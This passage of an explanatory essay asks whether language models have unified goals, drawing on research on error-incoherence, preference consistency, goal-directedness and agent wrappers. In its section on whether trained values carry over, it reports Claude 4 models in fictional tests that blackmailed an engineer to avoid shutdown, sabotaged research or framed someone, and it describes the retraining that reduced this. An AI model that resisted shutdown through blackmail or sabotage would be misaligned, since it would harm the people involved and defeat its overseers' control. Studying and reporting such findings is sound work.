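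Another model is also always wrong but chooses B, C and D equally often. Its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the squared distance from that average to the right answer is 1 + 3 × ⅑ = 1.33. The squared distance from each answer to the average is 0.67. The total error is again 2, but a third of it comes from variance.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
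|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last model is by far the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence. The measure concerns only the pattern of a model's mistakes, not how many it makes. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they report that the squared version gave similar results.)

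The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. For the software repairs, the list of tests that the repaired program passed counted as the model's answer.

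The most consistent result was that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. On an open-ended question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which would be surprising if it had a stable goal of surviving.

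As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less scattered on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps. But the networks had only one objective to learn, so the experiment can't show whether a model with many possible goals would settle on one.

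Letting the models reason longer reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced it more. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Does scatter mean several goals?

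Error-incoherence is a poor test of the unity claim because a model with several goals can get the same score as one that is merely unreliable. The third and fourth models in the table both score 0.5. The third guesses at random, while the fourth might have two goals, one that leads it to A and one that always leads it to B, with chance deciding which is active.

A system whose goals depend on the situation could even have an error-incoherence of 0, because the measure compares repeated attempts at the same question and the system's goals might change only between questions. For example, the agent with the toy and the juice always prefers juice in the kitchen and the toy in the playroom. If its designers wanted it to choose the toy in both rooms, it would make the same mistake every time in the kitchen and none in the playroom. Its errors would not vary in either room, so its error-incoherence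 would be 0, although it violates the unity claim.

A system with one unchanging goal can also score high on incoherence if it makes careless errors. One commenter noted that perfect play in some games requires choosing moves at random, which the measure could count as incoherence.

The comment appeared under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique by RobertM. The critique argues that the Anthropic paper's summary is selective, since in most of the experiments on size, errors became less scattered in larger models or stayed about the same. In Gemma 3, another model family, errors became less scattered on four of the five groups of questions.

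RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would pursue harmful goals coherently. One of the paper's authors replied that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would be unlikely to stay the same from one occasion to the next. The reply is reasonable for the situations researchers have measured, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well in tests and has a different goal in some situation the tests left out.

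The relation between length and scatter is also open to question. Another commenter thought it almost trivial that harder tasks produce more random mistakes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but suggests that a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, whereas a long one can be found for almost any answer. If so, the scatter comes from the questions rather than the models' goals.

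In reply to RobertM, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and revised the paper's accompanying blog post.

The measure provides some evidence about whether a model has the most worrying kind of unified goal-seeking core, a skilled planner with a fixed wrong goal. Another commenter argued that such a planner would know which action best served its goal and would usually take it, so its failures should repeat. Scattered failures on long tasks therefore count against such a planner, at least in the models tested, but only weakly, because a planner with a hidden goal would have little reason to let it affect the answer to a chemistry question.

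### Consistent choices on paper

A more direct test is to ask models what they prefer. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that a single scale of value predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model prefers a day's holiday to £50 and £50 to a new umbrella, for example, it should also prefer the holiday to the umbrella. The larger models broke this rule less often.

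Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in the same year that small changes in how researchers present a question can considerably change the preferences models express.

Both findings can be true. An agent could have one consistent scale of value when it must choose between two options, and a different but equally consistent one when it can also say that it has no preference. Similarly, the agent with the toy and the juice never contradicts itself within one room. A single scale that fits a model's answers to one kind of question is therefore good evidence that those answers are ordered, but weak evidence for the unity claim. A model may also act differently from how it answers. A stronger test would check whether the scale that best fits a model's stated choices also predicts how it makes the same trade-offs when booking travel or editing files.

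### Ability, effort and the observer

Agents can also look aimless because they are incompetent. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two problems by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. They estimated those abilities in controlled tests, calculated the best performance those abilities would allow on a larger task, and compared it with the model's actual performance.

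According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that goal-directedness, meaning how much of its ability an agent uses to pursue a goal, differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. Suppose two agents each finish 40 out of 100 mazes, but tests of their map reading and memory suggest that the first could finish 40 at best and the second could finish 80. Their performance is the same, but the second is less goal-directed because it uses only half its ability to reach the exit, while the first uses all of it.

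This is useful evidence about effort, but a model can try equally hard at everything it is told to do without having any goals of its own. The shortfall is more interesting because if an agent consistently did less than it could on one kind of task, some other aim might be competing with its instructions, or it might just have trouble combining several skills.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. They start from a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict its behaviour. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze seems to want cheese. But if the mouse is instead falling into a black hole, every move leads there, so random wandering works as well as anything else. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the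 observer has set up the problem.

Everitt's approach may handle cases like that one, because it takes account of what the mouse can do. It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour fits all of these descriptions, just as the grid-world agent's behaviour fits both "reach the goal" with occasional lapses and "reach the goal and pick up convenient keys".

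Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not store goals in a form that others can read off. That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because the networks were very simple and the classifier saw their raw parameters, not their activity while they worked. The maze-solving network's activity did reveal where it represented the cheese, but this does not show that reaching the cheese was its goal.

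Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour in a single setting leaves the description of a goal partly up to the observer. But changing the setting can often separate rival descriptions. For example, giving black pellets to a frog that snaps at flies would test whether its goal is to catch flies or any small dark object. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, under varying conditions, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. Such simulations could test fairly well whether an agent keeps one set of goals across situations.

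### Whether trained values carry over

The unity claim matters to developers because, if a model has one set of values, improving them in one setting should improve its conduct in all the others.

Nearly all of the training in harmless behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted. But when researchers gave the Claude 4 models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was that the safety training had not covered situations of this kind, so the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction.

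In one of these dilemmas, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not serve those interests once switched off, and that the engineer's affair gave it leverage. The planning was competent, and a shared planner given this goal could produce exactly this behaviour without any lasting wish to survive.

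Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22 per cent of dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

- **Examples of good behaviour.** About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
- **Examples with reasons.** When the AI in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of examples brought it down to about 1 per cent.
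- **Advice to other people.** The researchers got the same improvement from conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This took only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples.

The last result is the most informative about unity because giving advice in a conversation is very different from acting alone with tools, so the training must have changed something the two situations have in common. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

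In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories related to blackmail. The effect of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These values carried over so widely that they are hard to explain as a collection of narrow reflexes, but they also had limits that a unified core should not have. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the training attaches good values to a character called Claude, and that the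 model does not always play that character.

If they are right, a name can switch a whole set of values on or off, which would make those values situation-triggered even though they cover many subjects. Alternatively, an unfamiliar name may make the scenario seem more like fiction, and the model may have the same values but different beliefs about what is at stake. Repeating the test with the other name in a realistic setting would help decide between these explanations.

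Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be reconciled with Kutasov's results, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had worked best out of many. Together, the two accounts suggest that training can give a model values that hold across situations, but that how broadly they hold depends on the training.

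Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The blackmailing models explained what they were trying to achieve, but as models do more of their reasoning silently, researchers will have to rely more on methods such as probes to find out which goal a model is acting on.

A model can behave differently across settings while keeping the same goals. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to place Claude's replies on four scales, including one from warmth to rigour. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt how it applies its values to suit the context, and a model that is gentler with a grieving widow than with a programmer may have the same goals in both conversations. Evidence against a single set of goals would have to come from cases where the context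 shouldn't matter, such as the same person asking the same question in French and then in English.

### A planner wrapped around the model

If a language model has no central controller, engineers can build one around it. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe many programs that do this. In their *agent templates*, each part is a language model or a tool, and a fixed diagram shows which parts pass output to which others. They argue that designers should borrow these diagrams from psychology and older AI programs instead of inventing them by trial and error.

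The Modular Agentic Planner, which Webb and colleagues published in 2025, is loosely based on the prefrontal cortex. It has six parts, each a language model. One splits the task into subtasks, one proposes actions, one checks for errors, one predicts the state an action would produce, one evaluates that state, and one coordinates the work. The program uses them to search a tree of possible moves. It did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

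The existence claim holds for a program like this, and no probes are needed to show it, because the designers wrote the planner and can read every message between the program's parts. The generality claim is also fairly safe because, unlike the General Problem Solver, the parts accept any problem someone can put into words. The control claim also holds while the program is running, if every action has to pass through it.

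The wrapper does not necessarily remove the aims the model learned in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part of the agent proposes a detour to a useless key in 17 of 100 runs, and a second part evaluates these detours and approves one in ten. If nothing else interferes, the agent will collect the key in about 2 runs. But both parts may be copies of the same language model and share its association between keys and progress. If the evaluator approves nine in ten detours, the agent will still collect the key in about 15 runs.

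Asking many copies to vote has the same limitation. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones. A wrapper can therefore make a model more reliable, but it can also make any consistent bias appear more reliably.

A wrapper does not give an agent a single set of goals either, because it takes its goal as an input, as the General Problem Solver did, and the next user can give it an unrelated one. But many of these agents have a memory that lasts between tasks, and a designer could use it to add the same standing goals to every request. The complete system might then come close to having a unified goal-seeking core even if the model inside it did not. Its owners could read and edit those standing goals, but they would still have to test for any others the model had learned in training.
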